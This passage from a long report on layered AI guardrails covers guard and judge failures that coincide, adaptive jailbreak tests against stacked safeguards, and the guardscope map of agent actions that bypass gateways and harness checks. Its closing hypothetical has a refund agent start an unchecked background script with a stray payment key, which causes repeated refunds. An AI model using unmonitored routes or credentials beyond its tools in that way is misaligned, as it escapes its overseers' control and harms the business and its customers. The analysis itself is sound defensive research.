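Four of the seven safeguards returned Vicuna's own answer to at least 770 of the 800 messages. High correlations among these four mostly reflect this inactivity, so they are weak evidence that the methods have similar weaknesses. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the undefended model in any such comparison, so that two inactive layers are easy to recognise.

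#### The assembled stacks

Finally, they ran the adaptive tests against several safeguards at once. The guard model blocked so much that it hid the effect of the other layers, so they also tested a stack of the other six. This is the stack that let through 57% of attempts on Vicuna instead of the predicted 47%. The best of the six, the aggregator, let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five lowered the share of successful attempts by about seven percentage points.

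The prediction is the share of aims on which the program got past all six safeguards when each was tested separately. Multiplying the six success rates instead would have given a prediction of about 14%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to layers affecting each other. Chance probably explains part of it too. Two runs that each succeed on 74% of aims, with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on only about 67%. Counting only the aims that succeeded in every separate test would therefore make a stack look safer even if none of its layers did anything. The results for the improbable-text filter and the unusual-text check fit this explanation. Based on the separate tests, the expected success rate against the pair was 65%, but the actual rate was 72%, about the same as with no protection.

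None of the four guardrail pairs tested did better than its stronger member alone. Between 66% and 76% of attempts succeeded against the pairs, slightly more in each case than against the stronger guardrail. These differences could easily be noise, but the results give a company no reason to pay for the second layer.

With the guard model in the stack, about 2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 3% against the guard model alone, a difference of two attempts out of 300. On Llama 2, 6.3% of attempts succeeded against the six layers without the guard model. That was higher than both the 1.3% predicted from the separate tests and the 5.3% that got past the best single safeguard.

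A second method of adaptive testing used about a thirtieth as many trial messages as the first and again found no pair that stood out from the undefended runs. But it got 19% of attempts past the guard model, the one layer that had seemed to make the others unnecessary, compared with 3% for the first method.

### Antivirus engines and layered network defences

Companies were combining security products from different suppliers long before AI agents existed. *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009) tested 32 antivirus engines on 1,599 malicious programs that had spread to decoy computers in 2008. The researchers submitted each program daily for about a month to VirusTotal, which runs a file through many antivirus engines.

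No engine caught everything, and the best one failed in 0.027% of its daily checks. Of the 496 possible pairs, though, 163 did better than the best single engine, and 91 of those missed nothing. Some engines that performed poorly on their own were useful beside a good one. But the six weakest engines gained little from being paired with each other. Of the 15 pairs among them, 14 missed at least 11% and the other missed 9%.

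Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, analysed the same data without those six engines, so that bad products would not exaggerate the benefit of adding another engine. Of the 325 pairs among the other 26 engines, 80 (nearly 25%) caught everything, as did 52% of groups of three and 99% of groups of eight. Adding more engines after that made little difference.

The engines also differed in how quickly they caught up with new malware. This kind of engine can detect a threat only after its supplier has written a signature, a pattern that identifies that threat. Bishop and colleagues point out that a computer with several engines is exposed only until the fastest supplier has written one. Guardrails that suppliers update at different times could offer a similar benefit.

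These results look much better than those for judges, but both papers count how many combinations caught everything, and neither compares joint misses with the rate predicted by multiplying the individual miss rates. The data still show signs of strong overlap. At least one malicious program got past 14 of the 26 better engines on the same day. Each of those engines missed fewer than 10% of cases, and most missed under 1%, so this would practically never happen if their misses were independent. Combining engines still helped a great deal, as it did with the AI-written programs that Ron and colleagues tested.

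The test conditions also somewhat favored the engines. Gashi and colleagues note that 1,054 of the 1,599 programs belonged to only 81 families, so the sample was less varied than its size suggests. VirusTotal shared poorly detected programs with all the suppliers, which helped engines detect programs they had previously missed. The researchers tested only each product's signature-based detection. They used no harmless files, so they could not measure how many false alarms the extra engines would add.

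Boggs and Stolfo (2011), in *ALDR*, looked at combinations of different kinds of product. They warned that a product that tests well alone may be completely redundant beside the ones an organisation already has, and proposed scoring the whole combination rather than each product separately.

*Towards Practical Measures of Security* describes a Columbia University experiment that tested more than 40 security products on drive-by downloads, malicious programs that install themselves when someone visits a web page. The researchers then looked for attacks that a given set of products missed, and for the extra product that would best cover those attacks. Some layers were redundant and others complementary. The data date from spring 2012, according to the Columbia University IDS Lab's *Security Metrics*.

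Frei's *Correlation of Detection Failures* (2013), written for the testing company NSS Labs, compares how often security products missed the same attacks with how often they would if they failed independently, a comparison the antivirus papers had left out. Significantly more attacks got through several layers than independence predicts. This was true both for products of the same kind and for different kinds used in sequence, such as a firewall, an intrusion-prevention system and protection on the computer itself. Two guardrails should therefore not be assumed independent just because they sit at different points in a system.

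### Voting among mixed judges

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for mixed judges in *HeteroGuard*. They formed all 20 possible groups of three from six small open models from different families. Each group classed a chat model's answer as harmful if at least two of its three models judged it harmful. For comparison, three copies of Llama-3.1-8B voted under the same rule. The copies could disagree only because the settings allowed some randomness in their replies.

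The answers came from five chat models that each responded to the same 5,000 prompts. The table shows the median result for the 20 mixed groups beside the result for the three copies.

| Model that wrote the answers | Harmful answers caught (mixed / copies) | Harmless answers flagged (mixed / copies) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 43.6% / 49.6% | 3.5% / 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% / 51.4% | 4.7% / 6.4% |
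| phi-4 | 21.6% / 30.6% | 2.9% / 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% / 37.9% | 10.8% / 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% / 36.6% | 12.9% / 4.8% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the two GLM models, where the mixed groups flagged fewer harmless answers and a larger share of their warnings was correct. But the mixed groups also missed more harmful answers from those models. On the Qwen models, they caught more harmful answers but raised over twice as many false alarms. The mixed groups never both caught more harmful answers and raised fewer false alarms on the same model. In most cases, the difference could simply mean that the mixed groups were more likely or less likely than Llama to call any given answer harmful.

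Mixing did help in individual cases. For example, all three copies of Llama accepted a story about a girl humiliating a sexist boy, which the reference model labeled harmful. In one mixed group, Llama accepted it too, but the other two judges outvoted it. Answers with more votes against them were also more likely to be harmful. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to decide which answers need closer review, and say it is not a complete guardrail.

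The study has weaknesses as evidence about overlap. Its only comparison group of identical judges used Llama, and copies of another model might have done better or worse. The labels treated as correct came from a language model, Qwen3-235B. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of them against a second model, and the two agreed on 99, but only nine of the 100 answers were harmful according to either model. Majority voting is also more lenient than the usual guardrail stack, because it lets through a harmful answer that only one judge recognises.

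### Why the results differ

The two main studies disagree largely because their layers differed in how many cases each caught on its own. Yang's rule layer caught 86% of the dangerous actions, so it had many chances to catch what a judge missed. The unusual-text check in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack uses no model and so works very differently from its neighbours, but it blocked none of the messages that the program had adapted to it on Vicuna. The weak antivirus engines and the rule layer's poor performance on cloud actions also support the conclusion that a different method helps only if it works on the cases at hand.

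The studies agree more about layers that work in similar ways. Judges from different vendors missed many of the same cases, and so did products of the same kind in Frei's data. The antivirus engines are a partial exception, perhaps because each supplier maintained its own list of known threats. Chat models have no such lists and may have learned what counts as dangerous from largely the same text.

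Nobody tailored Yang's test actions to get past the layers, so the results apply best to an agent that makes mistakes, or to attacks written without knowledge of the guardrails. Yang warns that even a score near two full layers offers no assurance against someone who looks for actions that both layers miss. The antivirus samples were real attacks, but their makers had not designed them to beat a particular pair of engines in the study.

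Alotaibi and Ahmed used an adaptive tester, but on models that were already three years old. They chose Vicuna as the main model because it refuses few requests, and they could measure joint failures only if the safeguards failed fairly often. The 57% success rate is therefore a poor estimate for a current commercial model, which would probably refuse many of the same requests on its own. Their tests also covered only single chat messages, with no tool calls for a rule layer or gateway to check.

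Their method stops being useful when a stack lets through few or no attempts. On Llama 2, the stack with the guard model let through none of 300 attempts, so there were no misses to compare. Finding out whether the layers of a strong stack share a weakness would take far more attempts or a better tester. Yang's data have a similar limitation because all five layers missed the same action only twice.

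## Kinds of input that many guardrails miss together

The judges in Yang's tests missed many of the same actions (median φ of 0.43), even when they came from rival companies. Third-party filters often have even more in common. Most suppliers start with an existing language model, the base model, and fine-tune it, or train it further, on examples of safe and unsafe text. The product gets a new name, so a buyer has to read the model card, the supplier's published description, to find out which base model it uses.

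### What separate products have in common

One overlap is that NVIDIA and Google each built a guard on Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model. NVIDIA's guard covers text and images (*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model*, 2026), and Google's, ShieldGemma 2, filters images (*ShieldGemma model card*).

Another overlap is between guards built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. NVIDIA used it as the base of a second guard, as its *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* states, and Roblox fine-tuned Roblox Guard 1.0 from it. A company that replaced this NVIDIA guard with Roblox's would change suppliers but keep the same base model. Switching to NVIDIA's other guard would give it a different base model.

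Training data also overlaps. NVIDIA had people label much of the data for its Gemma-based guard, but it also used Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's Gemma to write examples and label some of the synthetic ones. NVIDIA trained an earlier guard, described in its *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* (2025), on explanations from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard also comes from the Qwen3 family. If Qwen models treat some harmful request as harmless, guards from both companies could learn the same mistake, though nobody seems to have checked whether they have.

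The lists of harms are similar too. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety 4B* describes its categories as closely aligned with those of MLCommons, an industry consortium. Featherless' *meta-llama/Llama-Guard-3-8B* reports that Meta's Llama Guard 3 follows the MLCommons list. NVIDIA's Llama-based guard has 23 categories, including violence, malware, fraud and copyright, but none obviously covers an agent that refunds the wrong order.

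Suppliers also test on similar material. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced with NVIDIA, compared guards on 7,232 prompts from three public sets. It scored no answers or tool calls, but recommended including tool calls in future tests. It also printed each guard's instructions, and those for NVIDIA's reasoning guard and for WildGuard, from the research institute AI2, open with the same two sentences. Tests on tool calls are harder to set up. Mozilla.ai's team reported in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* that it struggled to find suitable labelled data.

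### Tool calls written as structured data

Agents usually write tool calls in JSON, a format of named fields and values inside nested brackets. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialised guardrails on records of agents' work in this format. To make each record, they took a run in which an agent had completed a multi-step task correctly, introduced one problem, and cut the record off at the step where the problem took effect.

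The test covers twelve kinds of problem, with about 90 records of each. Five concern security, such as instructions hidden in a tool's output or a password passed to a tool that doesn't need it. The other seven are faults such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist.

Five of the specialised guards are free to download: Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and three sizes of Alibaba's guard. Asked only whether a record was safe, they accepted about 98% of the harmless records, but they flagged just 4% to 14% of the risky ones. (These figures average the results for the twelve problems. The paper's own averages for risky records are higher for these guards, apparently because they include the harmless records.)

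Given these scores, all five guards stacked together would catch at most 20% of the risky records, and at most 38% of those about security, even if they flagged as few of the same records as possible. All five missed every record in which the agent had made up a value for a tool call. A refund agent would make this mistake if it invented an order number.

The general-purpose models mostly made the opposite error, flagging harmless records as risky. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini flagged 92% of the risky records but also 83% of the harmless ones. The wording of the question made a large difference. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B wrongly flagged 86% of harmless records when it had to answer "safe" or "unsafe", but only 16% when it could choose between "harmless" and four named groups of risk. With those options, it still classified 83% of the risky records correctly.

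Chen, Huang and colleagues also compared the models' scores with their results on other tests. The correlation was about 0.8 with a test of handling structured data, but only 0.05 with a test of resistance to attacks in chat. The number of models is small and correlation doesn't establish cause, but these results suggest that two guards that do very well on chat could both fail on tool calls because neither handles JSON well.

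*ToolSafe* (2026) likewise describes guards made for chat moderation as struggling with the risks of tool calls. In a newer test, *TRACE* (2026), 18 guardrail models had much more trouble judging the working notes that some models write before answering than judging prompts or final answers.

### Documents added to the context

Agents often look up documents and put them into the prompt next to the user's request. Adding a harmless document can change a guardrail's verdict on the request, even though it shouldn't change whether the request is harmful.

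*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of five guards on 6,795 harmful requests from public test sets. Each guard assessed every request alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages on related subjects. The guards were three versions of Llama Guard and two general OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, instructed to act as guards.

On average, 10.9% of verdicts changed, and about 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a miss. The rate ranged from 3% to 24%, and Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. The researchers also had the guards assess 54,179 answers from eight chat models, with and without the documents in view, and 8.4% of those verdicts changed. They checked 150 of these changes by hand and found 64% were for the worse.

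A single document was enough to cause most of the changes. Random passages also caused changes, though usually somewhat fewer. She et al. tried giving the gpt-oss models more time to reason and telling the guards about the added context, but neither helped much.

All five guards therefore share the weakness to some degree, but the study doesn't report whether they changed their verdicts on the same requests. Their rates vary widely, which suggests that a stable guard could catch some of what an unstable one misses. Choosing a stable guard can be difficult, because gpt-oss-20B was the second most stable on requests but the least stable on answers.

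### Attacks unlike those in public test sets

Guards trained on public test sets, deliberately or by accident, can score well on them without being much better at catching new attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten downloadable guards on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points.

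Young suspects that the guards had seen some of the public prompts in training. The new prompts were also more subtle, so they might have been harder for any guard. There were only 145 of them, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. Whatever caused the drops, a buyer who picks two guards for their high scores on the same public sets may get two that are weak against the same new attacks.

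### Specialised domains

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails in eight areas, including finance, law and programming. They collected more than 150 official policies, extracted the rules, and had language models write examples that break each rule, along with harmless examples on the same topics. The table shows the share of harmful examples that seven of the guardrails caught.

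| Guardrail | Finance | Law | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Content Safety | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI text moderation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Google ShieldGemma (2B) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrail | 53.0% | 33.1% | 37.4% | 79.7% |
| AI2 WildGuard | 77.1% | 63.8% | 50.3% | 86.2% |
| Meta Llama Guard 2 | 82.8% | 86.6% | 36.0% | 86.2% |
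| IBM Granite Guardian (3B) | 86.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% | 90.0% |

A bank could stack the products from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google and still catch none of the harmful finance examples. The cause is probably a gap in what those products cover more than a malfunction. A filter for violence and sexual content isn't designed to flag a plan for insider trading, so a bank that wants such plans flagged needs a filter with a category for them.

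A high catch rate can come with many false alarms. Llama Guard 2 has the highest catch rate for law, but its other scores imply that just over half of the law examples it flagged were harmless. For Granite Guardian, that share was about 13%.

### Languages other than English

For languages other than English, there is better evidence that guardrails share a cause of failure than that they miss the same inputs. NVIDIA lists twelve supported languages for its Gemma-based guard, but the human-written prompts in its training data were all in English, and Google Translate produced the versions in other languages. Any guard trained this way could miss slang, insults and scams that never existed in English.

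NVIDIA's own results are mixed. It reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a guard misses harm or raises false alarms. The guard scored 0.85 and 0.86 on two English sets of prompts, and from 0.71 (LinguaSafe) to 0.97 (Aya Redteaming) on multilingual sets. These sets contain different material, so the scores don't isolate the effect of language. Young cites earlier studies that found guardrails consistently performed worse outside English. Measuring shared misses would require giving several guards the same cases in several languages and comparing their verdicts case by case.

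### Language models that make the same mistakes

Guards may also miss the same inputs because language models in general tend to go wrong in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, against 13% at random.

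Models agreed more on their mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. But accurate models also agreed more with each other, even when they had different makers and architectures. On the first leaderboard, agreement rose more with a moderate increase in one model's accuracy than with a shared maker. Buying the two best models from two companies may therefore add less variety than it seems to. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) used a different measure that also accounts for each model's confidence, and again found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

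*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is the more relevant result for a stack in which any layer can block. The other models were therefore right on some questions that the best one got wrong, but a stack can't make use of those extra correct answers without also producing more false refusals.

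These percentages describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong. They can't be used as φ, because two guards that miss the same case have both made the only possible error, which is accepting it. The studies make overlap between guards more plausible but don't measure it.

### When the judge and the agent are related

Shared mistakes are a particular problem when a model judges its own work or that of a closely related model. Kim and colleagues had each model grade other models' answers by comparing them with its own. Judges marked a wrong answer correct whenever they had made the same mistake, so they overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company. They underrated stronger models because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had got wrong.

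In the refund example, the agent might misread the returns policy and conclude that it covers a grinder the customer dropped. A judge that runs on the same model and reads the same policy is fairly likely to misread it too. If the shop's third-party filter rents a model from the same provider, the shop might not know that the filter and the agent are related. Kim and colleagues used exam questions, so the size of the effect for agent actions is unknown. They recommend checking each pair of judge and model against known correct answers.

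An unrelated judge removes the most obvious link, but models still tend to make the same mistakes, and Yang found no clear benefit from mixing vendors. Looking up the facts may help more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability has to come from better individual models or from grounding, which means tying answers to a reliable source. For the shop, that could mean checking the damage code the warehouse recorded when the grinder came back.

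### Guardrails that cover each other's gaps

Some guards do complement each other. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guards on the same 79,331 English prompts in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. Qwen3Guard caught 84% of the harmful prompts, more than any other guard, but only 55% of the 154 that came from StrongREJECT, a public set. Each of the next four guards caught all 154, so any one of them would have caught the StrongREJECT prompts that Qwen3Guard missed.

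Guards that work differently can have very different strengths. MD-Judge, a fine-tuned language model, caught 99% of violent prompts but only 43% of profane ones. EthicalEye, a much smaller classifier of an older type, caught 19% of the violent prompts and 92% of the profane ones. Together they must catch at least 99% of the violent prompts and 92% of the profane ones. But MD-Judge also flagged 41% of the safe prompts, and EthicalEye flagged 48%. An automatic toxicity score had labelled those prompts as safe, and some of the labels may be wrong, but a pair with nearly this many false alarms would be hard to use.

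In the tests by Kang and colleagues, the best guard also depended on the domain. A general OpenAI model instructed to act as a guard had the best F1 scores on social media, Granite Guardian had the best in finance and education, and MD-Judge 2 had the best in cybersecurity.

Guards built on the same base model can still produce different results. Qwen3Guard and DynaGuard both come from Qwen3, but in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen3Guard caught 76% of profane prompts and DynaGuard caught 48%. The two may differ mainly in how strict they are, rather than in what they have learned to detect. Qwen3Guard can label a prompt "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues counted that label as a catch. Without it, Qwen3Guard's overall catch rate falls from 84% to 47%, below DynaGuard's 67%.

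### What a buyer can infer

A difference in brand is weak evidence that two guardrails miss different inputs, since they may share a base model, training data and a list of harms. Even if their base models differ, they may still share the other two. The model cards are still worth reading because they may name the base model, and a shared one is a good reason to ask for a comparison of what the products miss before paying for both.

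Published scores set a lower and an upper limit on what a pair of guards can catch together. When both catch almost nothing, as several products did on finance, the buyer can be sure they share a gap. Otherwise the range is often too wide to help. For example, Qwen3Guard caught 73% of threats and MD-Judge caught 68%, so the pair could catch anything from 73% to 100%. The buyer needs each guard's verdict on each case to narrow the range, and suppliers rarely publish those verdicts.

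A guardrail that uses a different mechanism is more likely to catch what the others miss than one that only comes from a different vendor, particularly if it uses information the other layers lack. The shop's framework guard looks up every order number before a refund, so it would stop an invented one without having to detect anything suspicious in the JSON. It would not stop a threatening email, and it would allow a refund on someone else's real order unless its developers had also programmed it to check the customer's name.

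## Agent actions that no guardrail in the stack checks

The shop's framework guard can reject an invented order number only because the refund call passes through it. If the agent pays a customer by another route, the guard never runs. Two layers with different training data and methods can share this gap, because it depends on which actions pass through them and not on how accurate they are.

### Complete mediation

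A stack that leaves some actions unchecked lacks complete mediation, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. It also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because permissions can change.

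If a program can reach the computer's memory only through hardware that compares each address with the range the program may use, that one check covers every memory access. An agent's actions rarely all pass through a single point like that. If the agent has a shell, which is a command line for running programs, one command can change files, open a network connection or start another program. Its tool servers may run on the same machine as the harness and exchange messages with it without using the network, so those messages bypass the gateway. The agent may also hand part of the task to a sub-agent with its own tools, or start a job that keeps running after the tool call has returned. Such a job is checked only at launch, and everything it does afterwards relies on the result of that check.

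Such gaps can stay hidden for a long time. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that people don't notice unwanted access paths in normal use, because normal use seldom involves trying them. If every refund has gone through the gateway for six months, the gateway's records look the same whether or not another route exists.

### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to find out which actions a control really checks. They began by tracing how actions take effect in real harnesses and arrived at 15 action paths, with two AI models proposing and reviewing candidates alongside them. They then surveyed existing products and grouped the places where a control can sit into eight:

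- no control at all
- a gateway in front of remote tool servers
- the same gateway, on a network that blocks direct outbound connections
- the same gateway and network, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway
- the harness's own permission settings
- those settings plus a gateway
- a policy engine inside the harness process
- the operating system's kernel

For each pair of path and placement, they worked out whether the action would cross the control. The table gives their predictions for the main placements. The three placements that include checks in the harness share a column because their results are the same. "Blocked" means a network rule stops the action without any policy examining it, and "depends" means the result varies with how the company has connected the parts.

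| Action path | Gateway for remote tools | Gateway with forced routing, local tools included | Checks in the harness | Kernel, in principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in memory | No | No | Yes | No |
| File or network operation made directly by the harness process | No | No | No | Yes |
| Program started by the harness | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct network connection | No | Blocked | No | Yes |
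| Request to a helper program on the same machine | No | No | No | Yes |
| Call to a remote tool server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a local tool server through a pipe | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a local tool server through a socket | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool that calls another tool server | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Work handed to a sub-agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
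| Job handed to a scheduler | No | No | No | Depends |
| Background process that outlives the tool call | No | No | No | Yes |
| Model output that takes effect without a tool call | No | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request to a tool server that is not a tool call | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | No | Yes |

Aider, a coding assistant, picks file changes out of the model's reply and applies them, so there is no tool call for a guard to inspect. A tool server can also send requests to the harness, for example to ask for output from the model.

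Five kinds of action bypass every guardrail placed outside the kernel: direct operations by the harness process, requests to local helpers, scheduled jobs, background processes and requests from a tool server. A company could therefore combine a gateway, permission settings and a policy engine and still check none of them. Combining these controls gives the company more information only about the actions it already checks. A gateway can inspect a request's body and headers, while the harness has access to the tool's name, its arguments and where the call occurs in the conversation.

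Toyoda and colleagues say that combining controls adds features to inspect but not coverage. Their own table supports this for the five paths that stay open, but the claim is too strong for the rest. Forced routing blocks direct network connections, which checks in the harness miss, and those checks cover programs that the harness starts, which the gateway misses. Together, the two controls check five paths and block one, and coverage of another four depends on the wiring.

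The distinction between direct operations and ordinary tool calls is also unclear. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's tools for reading, writing and editing files as examples of direct operations that harness checks miss, but their example of what a permission setting can inspect is a call to read a named file. A harness that requires permission before each file tool runs would probably check more than the table indicates.

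### How guardscope tests a running system

The table contains predictions, so Toyoda and colleagues also built each placement and measured it. The harness replays a fixed script of 15 actions without a language model, so every run contains the same actions. Before the script starts, guardscope sends one action that the policy must refuse and waits for the control to refuse it and record the refusal. Otherwise, a control that had not finished loading would look as if the actions had bypassed it.

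During the run, the control records its decisions while a separate sensor records what the kernel observes. guardscope then matches the two records. An action the kernel observed counts as checked if the control recorded a decision on it, and as bypassed if it didn't. An action counts as prevented if a blocking rule outside the policy stopped it. When a control reports a refusal, guardscope also confirms that the kernel shows no trace of the action. It therefore never relies solely on a supplier's own account of its coverage.

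Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight placements with Pi, an agent harness, and repeated the gateway placement with a second harness, OpenClaw. The two harnesses produced identical counts at the gateway, which suggests that the results depend more on the placement than on the details of one harness. Most of the gateway runs used Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and the kernel run used a control called ActPlane.

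### Eight of fifteen actions unchecked

Seven of the script's 15 actions call remote and local tool servers. The other eight write files, start processes, open direct network connections or read credentials.

When a gateway for remote tools was the only control, it recorded decisions only on remote tool calls. Blocking direct outbound connections also stopped the script's two direct network actions. Another run combined the gateway with the harness's permission settings, a stack that many companies would consider thorough. That combination checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any policy evaluation.

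ActPlane, the kernel control, had nearly the opposite gap. It checked seven of the eight actions the combined stack had missed, allowing six and killing one process as it started. It missed all seven tool calls and a message sent over UDP, a simple network protocol. It missed the UDP message because of a documented gap in its hooks, the points in the kernel where it can inspect an operation. A kernel control could in principle check 13 of the 15 paths, but a product checks only the paths its developers have written hooks for.

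If ActPlane had run alongside the gateway and the permission settings, only the UDP message should have gone unchecked. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different depths, but they did not run this combination. Most of the products they classified are in the placements with narrower coverage, and gateways are the largest group.

The script exercises only four of the 15 paths: remote tool calls, local tool calls through a pipe, direct operations and direct network connections. So the runs tested only one of the five paths that no guardrail outside the kernel checks. The evidence for the other four is the design analysis, which is fairly convincing because a gateway can't evaluate an action that never passes through it. The script's process launches also appear to count as direct operations. Otherwise they would contradict the table, which predicts that harness checks cover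 programs started through a tool call.

The researchers chose the mix of actions, so eight out of 15 doesn't estimate how much a typical agent does unchecked. The unchecked share would be much smaller for an agent that works almost entirely through tool servers. The list may also be incomplete, since it has no obvious entry for hosted tools. These run on the model provider's servers, where a kernel sensor on the customer's machine can't observe them.

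An action counts as checked if it crosses a control point, even if a badly written rule there wrongly allows it. The judges that Yang tested evaluated every dangerous action they missed, so guardscope would have counted those actions as checked.

### What three suppliers document

A company can find many gaps without measuring anything, because suppliers publish what their guardrails cover. The table compares the coverage of OpenAI's Agents SDK, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails as AWS applies it by default, and Microsoft Foundry for agents built in Microsoft's agent service.

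| Event | OpenAI Agents SDK | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | First agent only | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieved text | Only as the result of a function tool with a guard | Only as part of a prompt, and developers can exclude it | In results from supported tools, or as a document embedded in the input |
| Tool calls | Only function tools with a guard | No | Eight supported tools, in preview |
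| Tool results | Only function tools with a guard | Not at the tool | Eight supported tools, in preview |
| Delegation | No tool guard on the handoff itself | No check on data passing between agents at the tool layer | Not one of the four scanning points |
| Final output | Last agent only | Yes | Yes |

All three can check the user's input and the agent's final response. They differ in what they can check in between, where an agent does most of its work.

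In OpenAI's kit, function tools are tools that developers write themselves. OpenAI states that hosted tools and the built-in computer, shell and patch tools don't use the tool guards. A newer edition of the same page adds two exceptions for delegation. Handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another, go through a separate route that skips tool guards, and OpenAI doesn't yet offer a direct guard setting for an agent used as a tool.

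A guardrail attached to an Amazon Bedrock agent applies to the prompts sent to the agent and the responses it returns, according to AWS's *Use cases for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* explains that nothing intervenes between the model choosing a tool's parameters and the tool running. Customers can also have a guardrail evaluate only the user's input and skip search results and conversation history, as AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes. In Bedrock's workflow builder, AWS allows a guardrail on a document search only if the same step also generates an answer, so a step that only fetches passages can't have one.

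AWS offers sample code that checks each tool call before and after it runs. The check before a call sends only text values to the guardrail, so it skips a refund amount stored as a number and any text nested inside another field. A content filter would not flag the number 180 anyway, but it might flag the nested text. Developers can also attach a different guardrail to each named tool, but then a refund tool added later runs unchecked unless they give it its own check. Amazon's AgentCore Gateway does the opposite and denies access until someone grants it, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults recommends.

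Microsoft's tool checks work only on tools that support them. Microsoft lists eight, including Azure AI Search, SharePoint and browser automation. A customer can switch the checks on for an agent that uses other tools, but they have no effect on those tools. Even with a supported tool, the customer has to select the tool checks in addition to the checks on user input and final output. In Microsoft's example, an agent has a violence filter on only user input and final output, so the filter does not scan its tool calls or their results.

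Adding a product from another supplier doesn't necessarily add a new checkpoint. The Python version of the filter in Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* plugs into OpenAI's own tool guards. It doesn't cover hosted tools, computer and shell tools, or agents used as tools, the same gaps OpenAI documents. If a company bought it to cover the shell tool, neither product would check that tool. Arcjet also excludes tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tool servers.

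Defaults also differ in less predictable ways. When agentgateway, an open-source gateway, sends requests to Bedrock Guardrails, it includes tool results by default but leaves out the arguments of tool calls. Microsoft says it also sells controls that evaluate inputs, outputs and tool calls outside Foundry. But a check that works with any harness still runs only if the harness calls it. In Microsoft's published specification for such controls, the host program passes in a snapshot at each step, and that snapshot has to include any session information a policy needs.

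### A gap in the refund agent

Suppose the shop gives its refund agent OpenAI's shell tool so that it can convert unusual attachments. An old reporting script on the same machine uses a payment service key that also permits refunds. When the payment service is slow, the refund tool returns an error. The agent then writes and starts a background script that uses this key to retry the $180 refund every ten minutes until it receives a confirmation. The refunds go through but the confirmations don't arrive, so the customer receives $180 several times.

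All five layers are running, and none of them checks the repeated payments:

- **Provider moderation** scanned the model's reply, including the shell command, as ordinary output. The script then runs without calling the model, so there is nothing more to scan.
- **The third-party filter** received the command as part of the conversation and found no attack in it. The harness doesn't send it the retries.
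- **The framework guard** belongs to the refund tool, and the agent used the shell tool.
- **The gateway** would have applied its rules to a call from the refund tool, but the script connects straight to the payment service.
- **The monitor** records a network connection every ten minutes, without the amounts.

No single supplier's documentation reveals this gap. Microsoft limits its tool checks to agents built in its own service, which seems acceptable if the harness has guards. OpenAI excludes the shell from its tool guards, which seems acceptable if a gateway checks every refund. AWS describes how its gateway evaluates the calls it receives. All three statements are accurate. To find the gap, someone at the shop has to read them together and also know that the payment key works from the agent's machine, which is not in any of them.

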